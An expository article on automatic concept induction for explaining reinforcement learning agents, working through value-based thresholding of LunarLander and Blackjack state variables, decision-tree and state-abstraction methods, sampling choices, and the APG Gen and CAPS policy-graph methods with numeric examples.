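# Automatic concept induction from state spaces for explaining reinforcement learning policies

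## Policies, states and concepts

Concept induction is a family of methods for explaining what a trained reinforcement learning agent does. The agent is a program that has learned by trial and error which actions earn reward. In most current work, it is a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and outputs an action. The description is often a short list of numbers or a grid of pixels, without the words a person would use for the same situation. Concept induction derives properties such as "descending fast" from the situations the agent meets and the way its network responds to them, without a person defining each property. People can then use these properties to describe which situations the agent distinguishes and why it acts as it does.

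Explainable reinforcement learning is a large field. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers, with 2024 as the last year of the search. Concepts have played a modest part in the field so far. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) describe concept-based analysis as underused for agents, compared with its success on image classifiers.

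### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. A state usually consists of several state variables, such as vertical velocity, each of which is a number or symbol. Strictly, a state is a complete description of the environment, while an observation may be only a partial one. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the key terms, points out that the field's notation often uses the symbol for a state even where the agent has only an observation.

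The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability.

Training aims at the total reward over the future, not at the next reward alone. Most work shrinks distant rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times its face value. Two quantities follow from this. The value function V(s) is the discounted reward to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy π from there on:

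V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π

The action value Q(s,a) is the same expectation if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards.

Suppose a lander is dropping towards the ground, γ is 0.9, and the only actions are burning fuel and waiting. Burning costs 0.3 now, brings nothing on the next step, and leads to a safe landing worth 100 on the step after that. Waiting is free and leads to a crash worth −100 on the next step. Then

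Q(s, burn) = −0.3 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 100 = 80.7

Q(s, wait) = 0 + 0.9 × (−100) = −90

If the policy is to burn in this state, V(s) is 80.7. If the policy is to pick either action with equal probability, V(s) is the average of the two action values, −4.65. Two agents with different policies can therefore have different values of V(s) in the same state.

V also doesn't show which action is best. In another state, waiting might be worth 80.7 and burning −90. V would again be 80.7, but the right action would be to wait instead of burn. A method that grouped states by V alone could put these two states together, and the group would be useless for explaining the choice of action.

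Many of the agents that researchers try to explain are deep Q-networks. A deep Q-network takes the state variables as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action, and its policy is to choose the action with the largest estimate. Researchers usually take V(s) to be that largest estimate. These estimates can differ from the rewards that would actually follow.

### LunarLander and Blackjack

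Two small environments recur in this literature. Both come from Gymnasium, a library of standard test environments that the Farama Foundation documents.

In LunarLander, the agent steers a small craft onto a landing pad at coordinates (0, 0). According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Lunar Lander*, the state has eight variables, and the six continuous ones are not in consistent units. The right-hand column gives the factor that corrects each one under the default settings.

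| State variable | Meaning | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|
| x | horizontal position | 10 |
| y | vertical position | 6.666 |
| vx | horizontal velocity | 5 |
| vy | vertical velocity (negative = falling) | 7.5 |
| θ | angle, in radians | 1 |
| ω | angular velocity | 2.5 |
| left leg | 1 if it touches the ground, otherwise 0 | none |
| right leg | 1 if it touches the ground, otherwise 0 | none |

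The four actions are doing nothing, firing the left orientation engine, firing the main engine, and firing the right orientation engine. The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, while each frame of firing subtracts 0.3 points for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode (one complete flight) counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points.

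Jiang and colleagues found −0.48 to be one of the useful cut points for vertical velocity, and they label it in units per second. But they probably cut the raw numbers that the environment supplies, in which case the craft is falling at 0.48 × 7.5 = 3.6 units per second at that point. The cut is in the same place on both scales, but anyone who attaches a word like "slow" to it should know which scale the number is on.

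Blackjack is simpler. The Farama Foundation's *Blackjack* lists three discrete variables: the player's current sum, the dealer's one visible card (1 to 10, with 1 for an ace), and whether the player holds a usable ace, meaning one that can count as 11 without taking the sum over 21. The player either hits (takes another card) or sticks. The only rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, so without discounting, V(s) is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. Below a sum of 12, no single card can take the player over 21, so the real decisions are at sums from 12 to 21. These ten sums, combined with ten dealer cards and two ace conditions, give 200 states.

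Jiang and colleagues chose these two environments because good play in them is well understood, so a researcher can compare an explanation with a known strategy. That is a sound reason, but the choice also makes the test easy. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) describes LunarLander as an environment whose few raw variables people can already understand. It contrasts LunarLander with MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which each cell of a 16 × 16 map has 27 features, making 6,912 numbers per state. A method that does well with LunarLander's named variables may not do as well in an environment without them.

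### What a concept is

A concept is a yes-or-no property of states. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function c from the set of states to {0, 1}, with c(s) = 1 if the property holds in state s and 0 otherwise. They note that two-valued concepts are standard and that their results extend to graded ones. Some concepts concern what the agent will do next rather than the present situation, and these come up again with the methods that read a network's activations.

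An atomic concept tests one state variable. Jiang and colleagues define it by an interval; their example is "low altitude", which equals 1 when y lies between 0 and 0.52. In Blackjack no cutting is necessary, because "the player's sum is 17" is already an atomic concept. A compositional concept joins atomic concepts by "and", "or" and "not", and since every concept is a 0 or a 1, ordinary arithmetic does the joining:

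- C₁ and C₂: C₁(s) × C₂(s)
- C₁ or C₂: the larger of C₁(s) and C₂(s)
- not C₁: 1 − C₁(s)

Suppose a lander has y = 0.40, vy = −0.70 and neither leg on the ground. Then "low altitude" is 1, "falling faster than 0.48" is 1, and "left leg on the ground" is 0. The formula "low altitude and falling faster than 0.48 and not left leg on the ground" evaluates to 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the compositional concept holds. The formula is also a reasonable description of a state in which the main engine should be on.

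Together, k concepts sort the states into at most 2ᵏ groups, called abstract states, each with its own pattern of zeros and ones. An explanation that uses only these concepts has to treat all states in the same group alike.

The formal definition is very permissive. Blackjack has at most 18 × 10 × 2 = 360 combinations of its variables, and any subset of them defines a function to {0, 1}. That makes up to 2³⁶⁰ functions, almost none of which anyone could put into words. The requirement that a concept be intelligible to a person excludes most of them, but it has no formula. Atomic concepts meet it fairly easily, since the variable already has a name and an interval is simple. Compositional concepts become harder to understand as their formulas grow.

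### Why images come with concepts and velocities do not

Matching a network's inner workings to concepts began in image classification, where *Network Dissection* (2017) compared single units of a network with labelled parts of images. TCAV (2018) measured how much a classifier's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, and ACE (2019) extracted the concepts from images automatically.

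Image researchers already had a vocabulary to start from. Network Dissection used Broden, which combines five existing datasets where people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. Each class in Broden corresponds to an English word, and a pixel can have several labels. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg, for example, is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a total of 1,197 classes. With such a list, researchers can find out what a unit responds to by trying each word in turn.

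People have no settled word for a vertical velocity of −0.48, and no agreed point at which a slow descent becomes a fast one. Images are different because people already sort the visible world into categories such as dogs and stripes, and had already labelled images for other purposes. Jiang and colleagues write that concepts such as "dog" are inherent in image datasets, which slightly overstates the case, since annotators added the labels.

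Jiang and colleagues argue that thresholds set by hand, say at −0.5, are subjective and often fail to match the control logic that the agent has learned. This seems right, at least in principle. A speed that is harmless high above the pad is fatal just over it, and an agent that brakes late will treat a speed as normal when a more cautious agent would already be firing its engine. The right threshold therefore depends on the task and the agent, which is the main reason to derive it from the agent's own values or activations. States made of pixels add a further difficulty, because a single variable (the brightness of one dot) has no useful name either.

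### Explaining a finished policy, or training one that uses concepts

Concepts can be introduced during or after training. Saulières uses the established distinction between post-hoc and intrinsic explanations. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the agent has learned, whether or not its policy is readable, while an intrinsic explanation comes from a policy that is readable by design, such as a set of rules. Among the works that Saulières classes as interpretable policies, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 train a readable surrogate, a second model that imitates an opaque policy.

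Jiang and colleagues work post hoc, leaving the trained network as it is and looking for formulas that match the activity of its units. Raman and colleagues instead build a concept-based policy, which first predicts a list of concept values from the state and then chooses the action from that list alone.

In a concept-based policy, the action depends only on the predicted concepts, so an explanation in terms of those concepts cannot leave out another influence on the action. A person can also change what the agent does by correcting a wrong concept value while it runs. But the part of the policy that turns pixels into concept values may itself be an opaque network. The policy is also a new agent, which may perform worse than the original and does not explain what the original does. Post-hoc explanation deals with the existing agent, so anyone who must judge a system already in use will usually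 need it. Such an explanation may be false, so it is important to measure its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces what the policy does.

Some methods fall between the two. *Prism* (2026) begins with an ordinary trained agent, freezes the part of the network that turns an observation into features, and sorts those features into clusters. It then trains a new policy that receives only the number of the cluster. The concepts come from a finished agent, but the policy that depends on them is another one. (A cluster number is not a yes-or-no property, though membership of a given cluster is.)

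### The order of work

Most methods follow the same steps, though not always in the same order. The first is to collect states, normally by running the trained agent and recording the states it encounters. For LunarLander, Jiang and colleagues recorded 100,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next) to generate concepts, and a separate 10,000 states to analyse the network. The source of the states limits which concepts a method can find. For example, a lander that flies well seldom tumbles, so concepts from its flights will describe tumbling poorly.

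The next step is to partition the states, either by dividing each variable into intervals or by grouping whole states that the agent treats alike. There are usually too many pieces, or they are too simple to explain much on their own, so methods combine them into formulas or select a small subset.

The concepts then need names, although this step can come earlier, because a concept bank (a fixed list of candidates from which a method selects) often consists of phrases that a person or a language model wrote beforehand. Where concepts come out of the data without names, Zhang and colleagues maintain that people still have to do a good deal of grouping, pruning and alignment to make them readable. They preferred expert-specified features for their own system. "Automatic" in this literature therefore often describes the partitioning better than it describes the finished vocabulary.

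The last step is to check the concepts against the policy, for example by altering a state so that a concept no longer holds and observing whether the agent changes its action. A sensible name is not enough, since "fast descent" would read just as well if the agent's actions did not depend on its speed of descent.

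## Cutting state variables into intervals with the value function

A continuous variable such as vertical velocity needs at least one threshold before it can serve as a concept. Jiang and colleagues divide each state variable separately into a small number of intervals, placing the thresholds where the agent's value function changes most. They call this value-sensitive discretization.

### The procedure

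1. Run the trained agent and record the states it meets.
2. Compute V(s) for every recorded state.
3. Take one state variable, sort the recorded states by it, and try a cut between each pair of neighbours. Keep the cut that reduces the variance of V the most.
4. Look for further cuts in the same way inside the resulting intervals, until there are K intervals.
5. Turn each interval into an atomic concept.

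The variance of V is the average squared distance between V(s) and its mean. If a cut divides n states into n_L states on the left and n_R on the right, it reduces the variance by

ΔVar = Var(all) − (n_L/n) × Var(left) − (n_R/n) × Var(right)

Some algebra turns this into an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

ΔVar = (n_L/n) × (n_R/n) × (mean V on the left − mean V on the right)²

A cut therefore scores well if the two sides differ in average value and neither side is tiny. Only the order of the states along the variable matters, so changing the variable's units changes the threshold but not which states fall on each side.

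Extra intervals never make the fit to V worse, so variance reduction alone gives no reason to stop. For that, the method uses a reconstruction error. Suppose that someone knows only which interval a state is in, and guesses that its value is the mean value of that interval, V̄ₖ. The average squared error of these guesses is

E(K) = (1/n) × Σₖ Σ (V(s) − V̄ₖ)²

where the inner sum runs over the states in interval k. (Leaving out the factor 1/n rescales the curve without changing its shape.) E(K) usually falls steeply at first and then levels off. The method sets K at the bend, or "elbow", after which another interval brings little improvement.

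### A worked example

Take six invented states of a lander, sorted by vertical velocity:

| Vertical velocity | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(s) | 10 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 40 |

The mean of V is 50 and its variance is 866.7. There are five possible cuts, each halfway between two neighbours.

| Cut at | Mean V below the cut | Mean V above the cut | Variance reduction |
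|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 10 | 58 | 320 |
| −0.6 | 15 | 67.5 | 612.5 |
| −0.4 | 30 | 70 | 400 |
| −0.15 | 42.5 | 65 | 112.5 |
| 0.15 | 52 | 40 | 20 |

The first cut is at −0.6. The two states below it have a variance of 25, and the four above it have a variance of 368.75. The first formula therefore gives 866.7 − (2/6) × 25 − (4/6) × 368.75 = 612.5, as in the table.

The next cut has to fall inside one of the two intervals. In the upper one, a cut at 0.15 separates the values 60, 80 and 90 from the 40 of the rising craft and reduces the variance there by 252.1, far more than any other cut. In the first round this cut was the worst of the five, because the low values of the fast-falling states masked the drop in value for the rising craft. A threshold that scores poorly at first can become the best one after another cut, which is a good reason to repeat the search after each cut instead of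 taking the three highest scores from the first table.

The reconstruction error is 866.7, 254.2, 86.1, 16.7, 8.3 and 0 for K = 1 through 6, respectively. The elbow isn't obvious. Someone who likes short explanations could stop at K = 2, which only distinguishes falling faster than 0.6 from everything else. K = 3 adds a concept for rising, and K = 4 separates −0.5 from the gentler speeds. All three choices are defensible, and they produce different vocabularies. The elbow narrows the choice of K, but a person still has to make it unless the method includes an exact rule for finding the bend.

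### The thresholds for LunarLander

In LunarLander, Jiang and colleagues applied the procedure to their 100,000 recorded transitions and settled on K = 4, which gives three cuts per continuous variable. The cuts on horizontal position are at −0.02, 0.12 and 0.23. After the correction for units, these are −0.2, 1.2 and 2.3, with the centre of the pad at 0. The limit for "low altitude" and the cut at −0.48 on vertical velocity come from the same run. Two of the cuts on angular velocity are only 0.004 apart.

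Six continuous variables with four intervals each give 24 atomic concepts, and the two leg contacts, which are already 0 or 1, bring the total to 26. Since a state lies in exactly one interval of each variable, these concepts can form 4⁶ × 2² = 16,384 patterns, with an average of about six recorded transitions per pattern. Jiang and colleagues then combine the atomic concepts into formulas for single neurons, so any oddity in the thresholds carries over into those formulas.

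The cuts on horizontal position are odd because they distinguish three zones to the right of the pad's centre and hardly any to the left, although the task is nearly symmetric. If left and right are swapped and the two side engines exchanged, the craft faces the same problem. Craft at −0.05 and −0.9 fall into the same interval, while craft at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 fall into three different ones. An explanation built on these concepts could therefore describe the agent as "far to the right" but not as "far to the left".

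Some of this follows from the method. If V rises towards the pad and falls equally on both sides, a cut at the centre leaves the same average value on each side and so does not reduce the variance. Three cuts can only be symmetric if one of them is at the centre, so even a perfectly symmetric value function would produce lopsided cuts when K is 4. An odd K would suit such a variable better.

The agent may also be lopsided. The cuts at −0.02 and 0.12 are equally far from 0.05, which would fit a network whose estimated value peaks slightly to the right of the centre. Alternatively, the recorded flights may have drifted to the right more often than to the left. To help separate these causes, one could flip the signs of horizontal position, horizontal velocity, angle and angular velocity in the recorded states, swap the legs, and run the procedure again with V computed for the flipped states.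 If the cuts move to −0.23, −0.12 and 0.02, the value function is symmetric and the lopsidedness comes from the sample or the method. If most of them stay on the right, the network itself treats the two sides differently.

The two close cuts on angular velocity are harder to defend as concepts. After correction, 0.004 is 0.01 radians per second, or a little over half a degree per second. Nobody watching the craft could tell whether it was inside that interval. The variance formula allows such narrow intervals because it weights each interval by its number of states, regardless of width. An interval that holds a fifth of the states, with an average value 50 points above the rest, reduces the variance by 0.2 × 0.8 × 50² = 400. Craft that have stopped turning could produce such a cluster, since they all have nearly the same angular velocity. In that case the interval corresponds to a real condition,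 but "has stopped turning" would be a better concept than two thresholds with three decimal places.

Setting a minimum interval width guards against very narrow intervals when inducing thresholds this way. Repeating the procedure on different random selections of whole flights also helps, by showing which thresholds vary too much between selections to be worth naming.

### When value depends on two variables together

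Cutting one variable at a time fails when the meaning of a variable depends on another. Moving right is good for a craft to the left of the pad and bad for a craft to the right of it. Suppose the sample contains equally many states of four kinds, with these values:

| | Moving left (vx = −0.2) | Moving right (vx = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the pad (x = −0.5) | 20 | 80 |
| Right of the pad (x = 0.5) | 80 | 20 |

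The variance of V is 900. A cut on x at 0 leaves an average V of 50 on each side, so it does not reduce the variance. Neither does a cut on vx. The two variables together determine V, but the procedure cuts neither of them.

In a real sample, the four kinds of state would not be equally common, and the procedure would then find cuts. Suppose that among 100 states, 40 are left of the pad and moving right, 10 are left and moving left, 30 are right and moving left, and 20 are right and moving right. The variance is 756. Cutting x at 0 reduces it by 36, and cutting vx at 0 reduces it by 6. These small reductions only reflect how often each situation came up in the recorded flights. With other proportions, they would change or disappear, although the agent's value function would be the same.

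Most pairs of variables interact less completely than this. Suppose V is 70 for a craft that is high and falling fast, 60 for high and slow, −40 for low and fast, and 90 for low and slow. The total variance is 2,525. A cut between fast and slow removes 900 of it, and a cut between high and low would remove 400. The remaining 1,225, nearly half, comes from the interaction between altitude and falling speed. Because both cuts exist, a compositional concept such as "low and falling fast" can capture that remainder. In the example with the pad, there may be no thresholds from which to build such a concept.

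One remedy is to add the product of x and vx as a variable. It is negative when the craft is moving towards the pad and positive when it is moving away, and a cut at 0 removes all 900. But someone has to think of this product first, which brings back the human effort that the method was meant to save. A program could instead try all products of two variables. This would take little computation in LunarLander, where the six continuous variables form only 15 pairs, but the resulting concepts would be harder to read and most of the products would have no intuitive meaning.

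### Older trees that split state spaces

Researchers split state spaces where values differ long before they used the idea to explain neural networks. The G algorithm, which Chapman and Kaelbling (1991) introduced in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, makes these splits while the agent is still learning. As Kaelbling (1996) describes it in *Decision Trees*, each state is a list of bits, and the algorithm begins by treating the whole environment as one state. It gathers statistics on each bit and looks for one where the Q-values differ significantly between states with a 1 and states with a 0. When it finds one, it splits the states by that bit and repeats the process within each group, forming a decision tree.

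G was originally meant to improve learning. It coped with many irrelevant and noisy bits, and Chapman and Kaelbling report that in one environment it reliably found the optimal policy, while neural networks trained by backpropagation never did, even with many different settings. Andrew McCallum built on this work in the 1990s with his U-trees, which can also split on what the agent observed at earlier steps. This matters when the current observation leaves out part of the state.

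G uses Q-values where the procedure of Jiang and colleagues uses V, and it stops when it finds no more significant differences instead of looking for an elbow. The most important difference is that each split in a tree applies only within its own branch. A tree can therefore set one limit for falling speed near the ground and another high above it, whereas their one-variable procedure must use the same thresholds at every altitude.

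Trees do not fully solve the problem of joint dependence, however. In the pad example, a split on x would leave two halves in which a split on vx removes all the variance. But the split on x brings no gain by itself, so an algorithm that looks only one step ahead never makes it. Kaelbling points out that G has this weakness and cannot find partitions in which attributes matter only in combination. The one-variable procedure has the same weakness and, unlike a tree, cannot make a later cut depend on an earlier one.

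In return, it is simpler. Each of its concepts is about one variable and holds everywhere, while a leaf of a tree is a chain of conditions that describes a group of whole states. It is also not certain that people find trees easy to read. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the use of decision trees for explaining policies back to G, and observes that a more recent tree method in this line, by Roth and colleagues (2019), came without any experiments on people, so its claim to be more interpretable remains unsettled.

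### Mirror-image states, and what to measure instead of V

Jiang and colleagues present their thresholds as capturing the strategic decision boundaries relevant to the agent's assessment of value. But the points where value changes need not be the points where the agent changes its action. Suppose a lander tilts to one side or the other, and engine A is right for negative tilts and engine B for positive ones. (The numbers are invented again.)

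| Tilt | Q(s, engine A) | Q(s, engine B) | V(s) | Engine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 40 | 20 | 40 | A |
| −0.1 | 80 | 70 | 80 | A |
| 0.1 | 70 | 80 | 80 | B |
| 0.3 | 20 | 40 | 40 | B |

The procedure cuts at −0.2 and 0.2. These two cuts divide the tilts into three intervals, within each of which V is constant. The reconstruction error is now 0 and the search is over. Yet the middle interval contains both −0.1, where the agent fires engine A, and 0.1, where it fires engine B. The concepts reproduce V perfectly and can't explain the choice of engine for a craft that is nearly upright. (For strong tilts they can, because an interval cannot include −0.3 and 0.3 without everything in between.)

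An alternative is to cut by the chosen action. Variance makes no sense for labels such as "A" and "B", but the search can just as well minimize the share of states whose action differs from the most common one in their interval. A single cut at 0 reduces this share from one half to zero, so the search stops with two intervals. The resulting concepts indicate which engine the agent fires, but they don't distinguish a slight tilt from a dangerous one.

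A third option is to use all the action values, which determine both V and the chosen action, by adding the variance of Q(s, A) to that of Q(s, B). The total variance here is 1,137.5. The cuts at −0.2 and 0.2 still come first, and they leave a variance of only 25, or about 2 percent. Someone who applied the elbow rule would probably stop there and miss the cut at 0. This happens because the action values in a state tend to be high or low together, so most of their variance reflects how good the state is, and little reflects which action is better.

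It helps to subtract V(s) from each action value first. The result, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the action's advantage, which in this setting is 0 for the chosen action and negative for a worse one. For the four tilts, engine A has advantages of 0, 0, −10 and −20, and engine B has −20, −10, 0 and 0. Their total variance is 137.5. A cut at the decision boundary, a tilt of 0, removes 112.5 of this, or 82 percent, so it is now the first cut chosen.

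V is a reasonable signal for concepts that describe promising and dangerous situations. Advantages seem clearly better for concepts that explain why the agent fires one engine and not the other. A researcher can also cut by both and keep all the thresholds. V is practical because it is a single number per state and exists for any agent, including those that choose from a continuous range of actions and have no list of Q-values to add up.

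The theory of state abstraction supports some caution about V. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list five ways to merge states, according to what the merging preserves. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of an environment, consisting of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) From the finest to the coarsest, they preserve:

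- the rewards and transitions of each action
- the action values under every policy
- the action values under the best policy
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

None of the kinds of merging in the list preserves only V. The G algorithm is of the third kind, and McCallum's "utile distinction" is of the fourth.

In a small grid world with four state variables, Walsh and colleagues worked out which variables the last three kinds need. Preserving the best action values required the two coordinates and a colour, preserving the best action and its value required the two coordinates, and preserving the best action alone required only one coordinate. A program that planned with this last, coarsest version arrived at a policy that was not optimal in the full environment. This is provably impossible with the other four kinds.

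These guarantees are about finding a good policy, whereas an explanation is about a policy that already exists. A partition that preserves only the chosen action can therefore still describe a trained agent without error. But it loses information about the action's consequences, and explaining why the agent acts usually requires some of that information.

Cutting by the chosen action can also make an irrelevant variable appear to matter, as Jong and Stone (2005) demonstrate in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. They call a variable "policy irrelevant" in a state if some optimal policy takes the same action there whatever the value of that variable. In a toy environment with four states, they ran a standard learning algorithm until it found an optimal policy, but the learned Q-values still made an irrelevant variable appear to matter. When two actions are equally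 good, small errors in the estimates determine which one is chosen, so the chosen action can differ from state to state because of these errors alone.

Their solution was to train 25 times independently and use a statistical test to see whether an action was consistently worse. For concept induction, this works if the goal is to find which distinctions the task requires, because repeated training filters out chance differences. But someone explaining one particular agent has to take its estimates as they are, since even a chance difference between two Q-values determines what that agent does. Reporting the size of the difference would still be useful, so that readers don't look for a strategy behind a near-tie.

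### Which states to sample

If an agent flies well, a sample of its own flights can leave out a threshold altogether. Suppose the agent in the first worked example never falls faster than 0.6. The sample then lacks the first two states, and the remaining values are 60, 80, 90 and 40. The best cut is now at 0.15, and there can be no cut at −0.6. The value function has not changed, but the vocabulary no longer includes the boundary between a safe and a dangerous descent.

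Recording the agent's own flights produces concepts that describe the situations the agent actually faces, and the network's estimates of V are likely to be most accurate in states similar to those it trained on. But these flights contain little of the trouble that people most often want explained. Large samples also help less than one might expect, because consecutive states are nearly identical. If a flight lasts 250 steps, 100,000 transitions come from only 400 flights.

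One could instead sample states at random from the whole range of every variable. This would cover fast falls and strong tilts, but many of the combinations would be impossible, such as a craft with both legs on the ground at a great height. The network would still output values for these states, but thresholds based on them would do little to explain the agent's behaviour. A compromise is to let the agent fly but disturb it with random pushes or an occasional random action. The resulting states are physically possible, and in some of them the craft is in trouble. Anyone who presents induced concepts should state which sampling method they used, since the same agent can yield different thresholds under each.

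Jong and Stone faced a similar choice in a simulated taxi task. The taxi moves on a 5 × 5 grid, and the state also includes the passenger's location and destination, which makes 500 states. Because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, they tested for irrelevance only in states visited on a few runs and trained a classifier to extend the results to the rest. The destination was irrelevant while the passenger was waiting at the corner they examined. Once the passenger was in the taxi, the destination mattered in all but four squares, where driving north was right in any case. A procedure that evaluates the destination by itself, averaging over all states, would mix these two situations.

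Unlike the variance method, their test also compares states that agree on all other variables. Without such a comparison, a variable can get thresholds just because it is correlated with another variable that affects V. Suppose that V depends only on speed, with 50 for fast and 90 for slow, and that the agent always descends fast when it is high and slowly when it is low. In its recorded flights, a cut on altitude then removes all of the variance in V, just as a cut on speed does. "Low altitude" becomes a concept, although altitude has no effect on the network's estimate. Detecting this requires changing the altitude while keeping the speed fixed and computing V again, in states the agent would never have reached by itself.

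## Grouping whole states into abstract states

Methods that group whole states can use several variables at once, unlike the one-variable procedure of Jiang and colleagues. These methods need a criterion for when two states are alike, and different criteria produce different abstract states. Two states may count as alike if they lead to the same action, have similar values, depend on the same variables, lie on the same likely route, or follow the same simple formula.

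Most of the methods below date from 2019 to 2023 and were tested in small environments. Their results are now old and don't show the limits of the approach. The most recent method, from November 2025, fits linear policies to regions.

### Grouping by action and value

The abstract policy graph is the starting point for much of this work. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it as a graph whose nodes are abstract states, each labelled with the action that the agent takes there. The edges give the probability of moving from one abstract state to another. Their algorithm, APG Gen, needs a deterministic policy, its value function, and a set of recorded transitions, which can be left over from training. It also needs binary features, so someone has to convert continuous variables first, for example into intervals. It then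 works as follows:

1. Discard every transition in which the recorded action differs from the one the finished policy would choose.
2. Sort the remaining transitions into one group per action.
3. Compute how important each feature is for V within each group.
4. Find the highest importance in any group, split that group by that feature, and recompute the importances in both halves. Repeat until no importance exceeds a cutoff ε.
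5. Count where the transitions of each group lead. If 40 of 50 transitions stay in the group, 8 lead to a second group and 2 end the episode, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04.

APG Gen sorts states by action first, so it separates the mirror-image tilts of −0.1 and 0.1 from the start, which dividing states by V could not do.

The importance of a binary feature depends on two things. Let q₀ and q₁ be the average values of the states where the feature is 0 and 1, and let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of those states in the group. Then

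I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁)

Squaring both sides gives

I² = p₀ × p₁ × (q₀ − q₁)²

This is the variance reduction of a cut, with p₀ and p₁ replacing the shares on the left and right. So within a group, APG Gen ranks binary features exactly as the variance method would, but its splits form trees, as in the G algorithm.

Suppose a feature records whether an engine is faulty, and V averages 50 without the fault and 10 with it. If 20 percent of the states have the fault, the feature's importance is 40 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 16. If only 1 percent have it, the importance is 40 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 4. With a cutoff of 5, APG Gen would split on the feature in the first case and ignore it in the second, even though the fault lowers the average value by 40 points in both. A feature that shifts the average value by D is ignored if it is present in less than roughly (ε/D)² of the states, which is 1.6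 percent here. This is a serious weakness because people often want explanations for rare and dangerous conditions.

The importance of a binary feature is at most half the difference in averages, because the square root is never larger than one half. In the example, the rare fault has an importance of only 4 but changes the average by 40. Topin and Veloso interpret importance as the change in V to expect if the feature flips, so they incorrectly conclude that once every importance is below ε, no flip should change V by more than ε. Splitting on the difference in averages would be safer, provided that both sides contain enough states for a reliable average.

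They set ε to the smallest gap between the best and second-best action values. This works in their test environment, PrereqWorld, where an agent must make an item from other items, some of which require further items. The agent loses one point per step until the final item is made, so action values differ by whole points and ε is 1. In LunarLander, two engines will have nearly equal action values in some state. The smallest gap would then be close to 0, and APG Gen would keep splitting on features that hardly matter.

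PrereqWorld has one binary feature per item, which records whether the agent has it, so 15 items give 32,768 combinations. Topin and Veloso gave APG Gen some of the states and tested whether it could identify which features mattered in a state. It was right over 93 percent of the time with 10 percent of the states, and 98.7 percent of the time with 80 percent of them. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because if only 3 of the 15 features matter in a typical state, calling every feature unimportant would be right 80 percent of the time.

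The graphs also stayed small. As the environment grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of abstract states rose more slowly than the number of items. This may partly be due to the reward, since V in PrereqWorld is effectively a count of the remaining steps, and states with the same count often need similar plans. A value function that combines fuel, tilt and distance from the pad does not group states with similar plans as reliably.

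Predicting several steps ahead requires the further assumption that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. Suppose a lander always takes ten steps to pass through the abstract state "high". Nine of its ten transitions stay there and one leaves, so the graph gives a 0.9 probability of staying at each step. Ten steps after the lander enters, the graph gives a 0.9¹⁰ = 35 percent chance that it is still high, even though it has always left by then. In Topin and Veloso's tests, predictions of later actions were consistently correct in deterministic versions of PrereqWorld, but in versions with randomness their accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps ahead.

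### Clustering with a tree and adding words

The nodes of these graphs have no names, and the graphs require binary features, which is a burden when the variables are continuous. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, kept the graph but formed the groups differently. Before clustering, they ask the user for simple statements about the environment, such as "the car is moving fast", and build a yes-or-no classifier for each. They also record fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, which would be about two flights of a lander at 250 steps per flight. This method is therefore even more likely than the others to miss rare situations.

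CAPS groups the recorded steps by state, action and value together, using an algorithm called CLTree. CLTree scatters artificial points evenly over the space and trains a decision tree to tell them from the recorded ones. Branches that contain mostly recorded points become clusters. Cutting the tree off higher up merges clusters, so a user can choose between a coarse graph and a detailed one. Alternatively, CAPS chooses the height that minimizes

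value score + average action entropy + α × number of clusters

The action entropy measures how mixed the actions in a cluster are. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and 0.69 if it takes two actions equally often. The value score compares the average value of each cluster with the value predicted from the graph. That prediction is γ times the average value of the next clusters, weighted by their probabilities.

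As printed, this prediction omits the reward earned on the step itself. Suppose an agent earns one point per step forever and γ is 0.99. Its value is 100 in every state, so a single cluster should give zero error, but the predicted value is 99 and the squared error is 1. The three terms also have different units. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the agent's task unchanged, but it multiplies the value score by 100 and may change which tree CAPS selects. Users therefore have to set α separately for each environment or choose the height by eye.

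In a user study, participants with CAPS graphs identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the next-best method. This difference is probably due more to the labels than to the clusters. McCalmon and colleagues found that their graphs were about as accurate as the earlier ones, and they criticize APG Gen's graphs for lacking natural-language labels. Adding the same labels to APG Gen's nodes might have removed much of the difference.

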